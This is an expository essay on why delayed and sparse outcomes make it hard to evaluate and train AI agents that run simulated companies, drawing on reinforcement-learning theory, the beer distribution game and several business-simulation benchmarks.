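Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between the models takes 16 runs of each, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 64. But cash in these simulations does not follow a bell curve. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were zero, zero and $11.3 million, and a fourth run could change its average by millions. The formula probably underestimates how many runs such a model needs.

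Scores in YC-Bench vary less, but three runs are still too few to settle a close ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. One of the three Opus runs ended with $750,000, so the standard error of the Opus average is at least $260,000, more than four times the gap between the two models' averages.

### Getting more from each run

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by giving both models the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. Suppose that agents A and B each run the company in the same five economies, with these invented results:

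| Seed | A's final cash | B's final cash | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 2 | $0.9 million | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| 3 | $5.2 million | $3.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 4 | $1.4 million | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| 5 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

A leads by $0.7 million on average. Without pairing the runs by seed, the standard error of that lead is $0.93 million, which is too large to show that A is better. Most of the variation comes from good and bad economies, which affected both agents. The differences between agents on the same seed vary much less, and their average has a standard error of only $0.22 million, so the ten runs give fairly good evidence that A is better.

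Pairing helps more when the correlation between the two agents' results is higher. If the correlation is ρ and the standard deviations are equal, a paired comparison needs 1 − ρ times as many runs as an unpaired one, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. Miller recommends pairing for question-and-answer tests, where he found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models. The reduction may be smaller for companies, because two agents on the same seed start in the same market but may have different customers and problems after a year of different decisions.

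The simulator also has to keep its random events matched between runs. If every event drew on one stream of random numbers, a single extra purchase by one agent could change all the later events, and the two economies would soon have little in common. Chen and colleagues therefore gave different parts of their simulator separate streams, so an agent that pays for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere in the business.

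Only simulators allow this kind of pairing, because nobody can hold a live market's conditions constant between runs, as Pan and colleagues note.

### Replacing one company at a time

Yan and colleagues extended the paired comparison to competitors with a method they call matched replacement. Eight models each run one company in a shared market. The researchers then run that market again on the same seed, but replace one of the models, say GPT-6 Astra, with a manager that follows fixed rules. The other seven models keep their companies and can react. The change in the eighth company's result shows what Astra added compared with the rules, and the changes in the other seven show how Astra affected its rivals.

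The design needs only 27 markets because all eight comparisons share a reference. Each of the three seeds has one reference market with all eight models and eight markets in which the rule-based manager replaces one model. Separate references for each comparison would have required 48 markets. Each market produces eight company results, for a total of 216, or 24 for each model and 24 for the rule-based manager. Results from the same market are not independent, since its companies take customers from each other.

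The method gives fairly consistent results for some models' own performance. Replacing the rules with Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol improved the company's result on all three seeds, by an average of $116,000 for Astra and $132,000 for Sol. Results are less stable in the middle of the ranking, where Qwen 3.8 Max came third with an average profit of $8,000. When Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups on seed 11 three times, Qwen's result, even averaged over eight markets, was a loss of $20,000, then a profit of $26,000, then a loss of $52,000.

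Effects on rivals are much harder to measure, because seven other models are also making partly random choices in both markets. On seed 11, Sol's presence appeared to cost Claude Sonnet 5 $340,000 in the first run, but only $39,000 and $48,000 in the two repetitions. Yan and colleagues measured each of the 56 such effects among the eight models five times, using the three seeds and the two repetitions. The average effect was larger than the standard deviation of its measurements in only four cases. The researchers describe these four as comparatively stable, but note that the criterion is not a significance test.

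Chance alone would produce about as many. If every true effect were zero and the five measurements were independent and normally distributed, an average would exceed its standard deviation about 9% of the time, or in about five of 56 cases. Four of the 56 effects had the same sign in all five measurements, and chance would produce three or four. This check is rough because three of the five measurements shared a seed and so were not independent. But it suggests that even 45 simulated markets, with eight companies in each, were too few to establish how any one model affects another.

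## How few and late outcomes slow training

Ninety-three runs per model can show which of two trained agents survives more often, if the difference is fairly large. Training takes many more runs because the training algorithm must also determine which of an agent's choices to change. For the 72-week company, it must adjust 72 decisions using one cash figure per run.

### One score for 72 decisions

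Developers mostly train language-model agents with policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods. The policy is a model with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ, and it gives a probability to every action open to the agent. Let π(aₜ | sₜ) be the probability of taking action aₜ in week t, given sₜ, which is everything the agent knows at that point. After a run, the algorithm changes the parameters as follows:

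θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the outcome, here the final cash, and b is a baseline, usually the average outcome of comparable runs. α sets the size of the change. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action of week t more likely, and Σ sums these directions over all 72 weeks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, derives the rule (without the baseline) from the probability of a whole run. That probability is a long product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses then drop out because they don't depend on θ. The developer can therefore use the rule without knowing how the market works.

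The drawback is that every decision in the run gets the same credit, since (R − b) multiplies the whole sum. Suppose that earlier runs ended with $1 million on average and this one ends with $1.4 million. The algorithm makes all 72 actions more likely, including a price rise in week 10 that drove customers away, and gives each the same weight of $0.4 million. If the run had ended with $0.6 million, the algorithm would have made all 72 less likely, including the wise decision to hire a support team in week 12.

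Over enough runs these errors cancel out. The bad price rise will turn up slightly more often in runs that end poorly, so the algorithm eventually chooses it less often. But any single update is mostly noise. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this high variance to estimating an action's value from a sample of complete runs.

A common refinement credits each decision only with rewards that came after it. This helps in a game that awards points throughout, but the company's only reward comes in week 72, after every decision, so it doesn't help there. Another refinement, discounting, gives less credit to decisions made long before the reward. At a discount of 5% a week, the decision in week 1 would get less than 3% of the credit given to the decision in week 72. Discounting reduces the noise but teaches the agent to neglect actions whose benefits come slowly. Developers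 of language-model agents usually don't discount when the reward comes only at the end, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026).

For a language model, each weekly decision is itself a long string of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The algorithm therefore has to spread one score over far more than 72 choices. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives typical sizes:

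| Task | Turns per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Web shopping and household simulations | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing faults in software | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct ones afterwards. If the run fails, the correct calls get the same penalty as the wrong one.

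### Thousands of runs to judge one decision

Customers and rivals react unpredictably, so suppose that each of the 72 weekly decisions adds an independent random amount to the final cash, with a standard deviation of s. In week 10 the agent chooses between two prices, and the better one adds s/2 more on average than the other.

Independent variances add up, so the final cash has a standard deviation of √72 × s, or about 8.5s. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of runs needed for each price is

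n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8.5s ÷ 0.5s)² ≈ 4,500

If somebody could score the week-10 decision alone, without the luck of the other 71, the number would be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ 0.5s)² ≈ 63

Methods that reward individual steps are meant to get closer to this second figure. Testing both prices on final cash takes about 9,000 runs. An owner running ten companies at once gets 7.2 outcomes a year, so the test would take about 1,250 years.

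The same runs can also test other decisions. If the agent varies its choice at random every week, 9,000 runs test all 72 choices at once, and policy gradients rely on this. But even if none of the choices mattered, three or four of the 72 tests would come out significant by chance.

The training algorithm also takes a small step after every batch of runs, whether or not the results are statistically significant, and relies on later steps to correct mistakes. Progress depends on how often a step goes in the right direction. If the agent tries each price in one run, the run with the better price ends with more cash 51.7% of the time, barely more often than chance. If the pricing decision were scored alone, the better price would score higher 63.8% of the time.

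In this example, the number of runs needed grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions per run, but this isn't a general law. Zhang points out that the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of runs and how the effects of different decisions are correlated, so no single multiplier fits every long task.

The size of the effect matters even more than the horizon. A decision that adds 5s instead of s/2 takes only about 45 runs per option to detect, even from final cash. Zhang calls decisions with such large effects bifurcation points, and describes them as rare but accounting for a disproportionate share of the variation in outcomes. An agent trained on final outcomes can therefore learn fairly quickly not to spend all its money in the first month, but it may never learn whether to raise the price by 5% or 6%.

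Noisy credit can also lead an agent to avoid risk. Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained on sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, a pattern the experimenters called an "echo trap". The company's agent might similarly stop advertising, hiring and changing prices, because doing nothing rarely coincides with a disaster.

### Comparing eight runs from one start

The baseline b removes some of the noise, and a good one removes more. A developer can train a second model to predict the outcome from each situation, but this model may be as large as the agent itself, and it is hard to make accurate when the only reward comes at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same start, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. Each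 attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here is an invented group of eight companies, with an average of $1 million and a standard deviation of about $0.8 million:

| Final cash ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage | −1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1.75 |

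GRPO makes every decision in the best run more likely, with a weight of 1.75, and every decision in the bankrupt runs less likely, with a weight of 1.25. It improves the evaluation of whole runs, but its basic form still gives all 72 decisions in a run the same credit.

GRPO works well for mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the questions would produce over nine million scored answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO suits language models particularly well because generating many answers to one prompt is more natural than having a robot try many actions from exactly the same position.

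Forming such a group with companies would be harder still. A group of eight one-year runs would need eight companies with the same product, money, staff and customers on the first day. They would have to be far enough apart not to compete, but in the same economy. Any difference between them would affect the advantages, so if one company were in a richer city, the algorithm would reward whatever its agent did. After eight company-years of work, the developer would have only one group, whereas DeepSeek's researchers had one for every question.

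Some groups would provide no training signal. Suppose the score is pass or fail, and only 1% of companies reach the target. Then all eight companies fail in 92% of groups, so every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. In most of the other groups, exactly one company succeeds. That company gets an advantage of 2.65 for all its decisions, whether it succeeded through skill or because a rival collapsed. Groups of 64 would help, but 53% of them would still contain no success.

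### Updates that arrive 72 weeks late

Late outcomes also limit how often a developer can update the agent. In *DeepSeekMath*, the researchers updated the model once after each round of sampling, then used the updated model for the next round. On that schedule, a thousand updates of the company's agent would take nearly 1,400 years, no matter how many companies took part in each round.

Starting a new company every week with the latest version of the agent would allow weekly updates from week 72 onwards. But each outcome would show which decisions worked for a version 72 weeks old, and the current version may no longer make those decisions or face the same situations.

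An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* gives some idea of how much old data can hinder training. Researchers trained one model on correct answers from its original version and another on correct answers from its current version. The two did about equally well early on, when the current version still resembled the original, but the second later did clearly better. Language models seem to be more sensitive to old data than earlier game-playing agents were, although nobody has a settled explanation. Developers can correct mathematically for the difference between the old and new policies, but the correction adds noise.

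### At most one bit per run

Another way to see the shortage is to count information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a run succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) bits

This quantity, the entropy, is highest when the result is hardest to predict:

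| Success rate | Bits per run | Runs per bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

At a success rate of 1%, a single company that takes 72 weeks per run would yield one bit about every 17 years.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start of pre-training and perhaps three for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering gets at most one bit in total. Ord estimates that the longer tasks developers now want agents to do provide less than one bit per million tokens. He also cites Steve Newman, who pointed out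 that an agent trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly if each project taught it only one bit.

Outcome feedback compares even worse when success rates are low. Suppose an untrained model would pick the right next word once in 100,000 tries. It gains about 16.6 bits of information if it sees the right word, but about 0.0002 bits on average if it only learns whether its own guess was right. A weak model therefore gains the most from seeing the answer and almost nothing from having its attempts marked. Each tenfold increase in the success rate tends to take a similar amount of computing, so a weak model could spend most of its training at rates where a mark gives it almost no information.

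Final cash is a graded score rather than a pass or fail, and a score that distinguishes a thousand levels of success could carry nearly ten bits. Ord accepts that graded scores raise the maximum information per run, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. The 72-decision example supports him. However finely the owner measures the cash, one run provides only about 0.0006 bits about which price was better in week 10, because the final figure mostly reflects luck in other weeks. At that rate, learning one bit about the price takes roughly 1,600 runs.

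### Few bits, but the right ones

Reinforcement learning works very well on language models, though it would hardly work if the number of bits of feedback were all that mattered. Developers have taken models from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and they sometimes see strong gains within ten updates.

One explanation is that the few bits are about the task. Most of what a model learns in pre-training has nothing to do with any particular job. In Ord's example, it may gain three bits from the exact wording of a careless online comment. Whether a program passed its tests is only one bit, but it is the bit the developer cares about. Training a model to copy its own successful attempts token by token tends to work less well than policy gradients, although it provides a signal on every token. If only the number of bits mattered, it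 should work far better.

This reply holds only for a model that can already do most of the task, which is a large concession. Such a model needs a small, precise adjustment, and a few bits of relevant feedback can provide it. Developers could not teach a model English this way, because an untrained model would never produce a good sentence to reward. They therefore train models on examples of agents at work before reinforcement learning begins, so that some of the first attempts succeed. For the reply to apply to long-term business tasks, current models would similarly need to be close to adequate at them already.

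The reply is persuasive for mathematics and coding but weaker for running a company. Whether a maths answer is correct depends almost entirely on the model's reasoning, so the one bit of feedback is nearly all signal, whereas a company's survival also depends on its rivals and the economy. Even in the best case, ten successive updates would take almost 14 years.

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning improves with more computing power. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times as much computing power for this training to match the gain from using 100 times as much when the model answers. He bases this mainly on OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 models. In the first of these charts, 100 times as much training raised the score on a mathematics test from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much computing power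 when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%.

This evidence is thin, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. OpenAI published the first charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and the slopes are based on only a few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each increase in computing.

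The shortage of bits probably can't explain a poor slope by itself either. If a model learned 10,000 times less from every run than it does from pre-training, the whole curve would shift but not become flatter. Longer runs could flatten it, because if runs lengthen in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more computing allows only ten times more updates. Tasks with longer horizons would add to this effect.

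### Whether longer horizons need more runs

In a 2020 draft report on when developers might build transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra tried to capture the problem in a single number, a task's effective horizon length. She defined it as the amount of data it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. She estimated the computing power needed for training by multiplying the computation per second of experience, the effective horizon length and the number of samples. If the other two factors are equal, a task with an effective horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much computing power to train on.

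Cotra considered effective horizons from seconds to years. Predicting text is near the bottom of that range because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next token. Running the company would have an effective horizon of at least 72 weeks if the agent learned only from the company's final cash. If customers leaving in week 14 are a reliable sign of a pricing mistake in week 10, the effective horizon for pricing could be much shorter.

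In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether a long horizon by itself increases the number of runs an agent needs. Researchers found long horizons hard in practice, but the best mathematical guarantees hardly depended on the horizon, and Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty. They conjectured that without those assumptions, the number of runs would have to grow as some power of the horizon H, even with only a few possible situations and actions. To make short and long tasks comparable, they kept the total reward for each run between 0 and 1.

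The conjecture turned out to be false. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) partly refuted it by showing that the main part of an agent's losses while it learns need not grow with H. Other theorists completed the refutation in 2020, according to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They showed that with a fixed number of situations and actions, the number of runs need only grow as a power of log H. Increasing H from 72 decisions to 720 raises log H by only about half.

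For example, an operator might choose each day whether to run or service a machine whose condition is always good, worn or broken. Each day shows what running or servicing does to a machine in that condition, so a trial of 720 days gives the operator ten times as much data as a trial of 72. The operator learns from all of it instead of waiting for the final profit.

The company never returns to the same condition, because its customers, staff and reputation in week 30 differ from those in week 10. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible situations grows, and a company has too many to list, so the agent has to generalise from one situation to similar ones. Theorists have proved that in some constructed tasks the number of runs this takes grows exponentially with the horizon, even when the agent receives a good summary of each situation.

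The number of attempts an agent needs can depend heavily on what it observes, even when the horizon stays the same. Suppose a combination lock has 72 switches with two positions each, so the horizon is 72 decisions. If the lock shows only at the end whether the whole combination is right, the agent may have to try all 2⁷² combinations, or almost five sextillion. If the lock stops the agent at the first wrong switch, each failure reveals that switch's correct position, so 73 attempts are always enough.

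### A billion records were not enough

Agents can still fail when they observe every step. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data overcomes long horizons. They trained simulated robots on four difficult tasks, such as moving a series of cubes or walking through a giant maze, using fixed sets of records instead of new trials. The largest sets contained a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. The researchers also removed other difficulties, such as interpreting camera images.

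All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Models up to 35 times larger did somewhat better on some tasks but did not master them.

Part of the reason is that many of these methods use temporal-difference learning, in which the agent estimates how good each situation is from its estimate for the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. For the company, the estimate for week 71 would depend on the one for week 72, and so on back to week 1. This lets the agent learn from every step, but errors in each estimate also carry over to the one for the step before.

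To check this explanation, Park and colleagues built a combination-lock task in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They varied the lock's length from 256 to 4,096 steps and compared a method that looks one step ahead with a version that looks 64 ahead. The one-step method got worse faster as the lock grew longer, and its errors were larger at positions further from the end. Changing the model's size or learning speed made little difference.

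Looking further ahead also helped on the robot tasks. An agent that estimated the company's prospects 12 weeks ahead would need about six links between week 1 and week 72, instead of 71. Park and colleagues also split the policy into one part that chose an intermediate goal and another that selected actions to reach it. Only the methods that combined both changes made real progress on all four tasks, and even they did not reach 100% success on all four.

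These results are consistent with the theorists' guarantee, as Park and colleagues recognise when they ask whether deep learning could take advantage of it. The guarantee covers what a suitable algorithm can achieve in a small world where it can keep a separate record for every situation, whereas the robot experiments tested popular algorithms whose neural networks have to approximate. The 72-decision calculation applies to an algorithm that uses only the final outcome.

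| Case | What the agent learns from | Effect of a longer horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 independent decisions | Final cash only | Runs needed grow in proportion to H |
| Lock that responds only at the end | Success or failure only | Attempts needed double with every switch |
| Small world, as in the machine example | Every step, recorded exactly | Runs needed hardly grow |
| Robot records | Every step, approximated by a neural network | Errors build up, and more data often fails to help |

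The first and last rows are probably the most relevant to the company. Its agent sees much more than the final cash, but has to rely on estimates to use that extra information.

### Training language models on long tasks

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, where they trained language models on extremely hard maths problems. The models made no progress when rewarded only for the final answer, but improved when also rewarded for progress on segments of the solution. In theory and in artificial test environments, the advantage of this method grew exponentially with the horizon. The method needs one reference solution per task, which is easy to supply for a solved maths problem but hard to imagine for running a company.

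*T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter agent that works through a computer's command line, in runs that can exceed 300 turns. Its developers trained it purely by reinforcement learning, but with more feedback than one pass-or-fail result per run. Each task has a set of separate automatic checks, so partial success earns a partial reward, and a second model estimates how well a run is going.

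So an agent can learn from runs with over four times as many decisions as the company's 72. But T1's developers could save each task's starting state and restart from it, and copies of the model produced the next batch of runs while it trained on the last. At one decision a week, a run of 300 turns would take almost six years.

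## Learning while the plan is still running

An agent can learn before week 72. The model's parameters stay fixed during a run, but after acting, the agent can wait for the effect, read the accounts and any other signals that arrive, keep notes and revise its plans.

This loop works well when the wait is short and the same situation comes up again. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online retail in which agents bargain with suppliers. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the best open-weight model tested, gradually bargained prices down over repeated orders. Suppliers reply during the negotiation, and the next order gives the agent another try.

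Pricing at the software company is harder to learn. If the agent raises the price in week 10, it sees the first cancellations in week 14, and by then it has made several more decisions.

### Overlapping effects

If an agent makes one decision a week and results take four weeks to appear, it always has about four decisions with no results yet. Suppose the agent raises the price in week 10, cuts advertising in week 11, hires a support team in week 12 and releases a new version of the product in week 13. If revenue then falls, any of these could be the cause, and so could a rival's discount.

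The agent could make one change at a time, but that is slow. If it waits four weeks for the first effect and needs eight more weeks of data to distinguish that effect from normal variation, each test takes 12 weeks, and a run has room for six tests.

Even a clean test can give a misleading result. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper on how organisations search for good strategies, asks whether a disappointing quarter shows a flaw in the business model or only temporary market conditions. An agent has to change course after some bad quarters to avoid failing with a bad plan, but if it does so after every one, it will abandon good plans too.

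### Corrections that overshoot: the beer game

Delay also leads people to correct the same problem several times. Suppose the company has four support staff and needs ten, and new staff start four weeks after the agent hires them. Each week the agent hires enough people to fill half the shortage it sees. It hires three people a week from week 10 to week 13, making 12 hires for six vacancies before the first three start work. If it had counted the hires who had not yet started, it would have stopped at six.

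*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, working paper 1987, published 1989) measured this mistake with the beer distribution game. Four players manage a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from stock and order more beer, which takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The retailer's customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees these orders.

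That single step caused large swings. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then all the beer arrived. On average, factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying.

A simple rule fits most players' decisions fairly well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of the shortage that a player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the 44 players averaged 0.34, and only five were above two-thirds. One factory manager had a β of zero and ordered about two-thirds of the shortage three weeks in a row, before any of that beer arrived. This manager's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager, with a β of about 1, faced even wilder orders from the distributor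 but smoothed them out.

Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a computer simulation using the best settings of the same rule. The true optimum was too complex to calculate and might have cost even less. But Sterman found the best settings by simulating the same game, so they were chosen with hindsight. He also kept only 11 of 48 games because the others contained bookkeeping errors, and he notes that this slightly favoured players who understood the game.

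Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. Players who believe this explanation will try to forecast demand better next time instead of keeping track of the beer they have ordered but not yet received. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung more widely further up the supply chain even when every player knew the distribution of demand.

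### When the wrong action pays first

Some actions help at first but do harm later. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, describes a plant manager who divides employees' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. Spending more time on production raises output almost immediately, but neglecting maintenance and process improvement lowers it only after a delay.

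A simplified version of their model shows how this misleads the manager. Suppose there are 100 hours a week to divide between production and improvement, and output is

output = √(production hours now × improvement hours 12 weeks ago)

The best split is 50/50.

| Change | Output for the first 12 weeks | Output after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at 50/50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Move from 50/50 to 60/40 | 54.8 | 49.0 |
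| Move back from 60/40 to 50/50 | 44.7 | 50.0 |

A manager who checks after a month sees the move to 60/40 raise output by almost 10%. If she later suspects a mistake and moves back, output drops by 9% at first, which seems to prove that the original move was right.

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) simulated four ways of learning to test whether more sophisticated learners avoid this trap. The simplest repeats whatever has worked. The most sophisticated starts with the correct form of the equation and estimates its parameters by regression. All four reliably found the best split when the simulated manager judged the delays correctly. When she misjudged them, learning slowed considerably, and in many cases she kept changing the allocation or settled on a poor one. The regression method had this problem too, because it matched each week's output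 with the wrong week's decision.

These results come from simulations rather than experiments with people, and the simulated task is unusually easy, with a single best answer that never changes. Real managers can also learn how long a delay is in other ways, such as asking an engineer. But Rahmandad and colleagues were trying to explain what earlier fieldwork had found at a manufacturing company, where managers who pressed their staff for more output had come to believe that the staff were lazy and that process improvement didn't work.

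### Credit for the steps before a sale

Many useful actions produce no reward by themselves. A product demonstration brings in no money, but it may lead to a free trial, which may lead to a contract. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, built a formal model of how an organisation could learn the value of such steps when only the last one is rewarded. As the actors repeat the task, they build a mental model of the value of each preparatory action. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* describes the process as gradually giving credit to choices that lead to perceived stepping stones towards the goal.

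The company's agent would learn from the first few contracts that free trials are valuable. After that, it could count a demonstration that leads to a trial as a success straight away, even if the contract is months off. This lets an agent learn within a run about things it does repeatedly, such as the hundreds of demonstrations the company may hold in 72 weeks, but not about one-time decisions such as which market to enter first.

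### Early bad luck

An agent that drops an option after a bad result also stops learning about it. Suppose good advertising channels earn an average of $5,000 a month and bad ones lose $5,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in both cases. The agent tries each channel for a month and keeps it only if it made money. It will wrongly drop 31% of the good channels and keep 31% of the bad ones.

The agent can correct most of its mistakes about the bad channels it kept, because they will lose money over the next 12 months and only about 4% of them will still look profitable. But it gets no more data about the good channels it dropped, so it goes on believing they are bad. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Learners become too cautious even if they interpret every result sensibly,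 because their own choices determine which results they see.

Long delays make the effect worse because they leave little time to try anything twice. Bankruptcy ends the search, and two GPT-5.5 runs in *E-Commerce Bench* went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled.

### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Those two agents ran out of money before they received any from their sales. In many other failures that look like a shortage of feedback, the evidence was available but the agent did not notice it, remember it or act on it, so more outcomes would do little to help.

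In the simulated startup that He and colleagues built to test whether agents learn from delayed results, about a third of the clients are bad. They offer good pay, but once the agent accepts a job, the work grows to at least three times what they advertised, and the company almost always misses the deadline. The simulator never labels these clients as bad. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so it soon loses any lesson it doesn't write down.

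The agent can look up each client's record of successes and failures at any time, and its instructions recommend doing so. The best models also noticed that the amount of work had jumped right after they accepted a job, so they did not have to wait for repeated failures to identify a bad client. The top three models accepted jobs from bad clients at a quarter of the next best model's rate. But in two-thirds of all runs, the agent's notes never mentioned avoiding any client.

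He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to undetected bad clients. They list 14 bankruptcies among the models, but no whole number out of 14 gives 47%, so the figure may measure something slightly different. "About half" is probably the safest reading.

They also call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, without giving a statistic. A rough check using their data on the 12 models gives a rank correlation of about 0.66 between how often a model writes notes and how much money it ends up with, compared with 0.32 for how often it inspects jobs before accepting them. This supports the claim but doesn't show that notes cause success, since a more capable model may both write more notes and make better decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than second-placed GLM-5 and still went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

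Giving agents a longer memory helped only up to a point. Three of the four models that He and colleagues tested did best with 30 turns of history instead of 20, but all four got worse when the history grew past their best length.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines quick and slow feedback in a simulated online shop. If a supplier raises a price or withdraws a product, the agent can see it at the next check. Refunds and bad reviews come only after customers have received their orders. The best combination of model and agent software ended the year with an average of about 59,000 yuan, which was 27.3% of the average for three people with no experience of online selling (218,000 yuan).

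Slow feedback explains only part of this gap. About 12.5% of the people's orders went wrong, compared with 15.7% for the best agent, so the people were only slightly better at avoiding trouble. Their main advantage was handling nearly five times as many orders. They kept looking for new products all year and moved into whatever was in season, while many agents did less and less. But staying active wasn't enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, with simpler software, kept working almost to the end and made only 41,000 yuan.

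Quick feedback may have drawn some agents away from slower work. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active in one setup, supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of the actions it still took. It kept reacting to supplier events but did little to find new products or change prices.

The failures in these simulations have different causes:

| Agent and business | Had the evidence arrived? | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
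| GPT-5.5, online retailer | No | It went bankrupt before any revenue had settled |
| Gemini 3 Flash, startup | Yes | It rarely took notes, and accepted 12 jobs from bad clients |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, startup | Yes | It wrote a rule to do one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn |
| Claude Opus 4.8, online shop | Partly | It wrongly believed that fewer products would sell better, and went from 47 products to three |
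| Qwen3.7-Max, online shop | Yes | It misremembered the end date and stopped adding products 83 days early |
| Kimi K2.6, online shop | Partly | It decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and mostly stopped acting |

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even an agent that gathered the evidence made poor use of it. GPT-5.5 ran a simulated supermarket for 180 days and checked all the important information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its net worth still fell from 30,000 to about 24,000. A fixed set of rules reached 132,000, partly because it could use data that the simulator hid from the agents. Agents could see a supplier's price at once but had to infer quality from later returns and reviews, and they tended to give price too much weight.

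One proposed remedy is to have the agent revise its overall strategy separately from its daily actions. An earlier version of *RetailBench* described such a system and reported more stable results than with an agent that only reflected on its past performance. The separation suits delayed feedback because the agent can react to an empty shelf today without rewriting its strategy before the last change has had time to work. But the evidence is limited, since the later version tests three standard kinds of agent software and reports only each model's best run, which does not show how much a separate planning step helps.

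### Accurate forecasts and untried plans

An agent that remembers everything and uses it perfectly can still settle on an inferior business model. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from a huge number of options. In every period, the agent predicts the options' results, picks one, observes what happens and updates its beliefs. It never sees what the options it didn't pick would have earned.

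Suppose the software company earns $20,000 a month from subscriptions. The agent believes that charging by usage would earn $15,000, but it would actually earn $30,000. Subscriptions bring in the predicted $20,000 every month. The agent's forecasts are accurate and its choice is the best one given its beliefs, so it has no reason to try anything else. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The paper proves that its agents eventually come very close to one, and that they can stop trying new business models long before they have tried every one in the catalogue.

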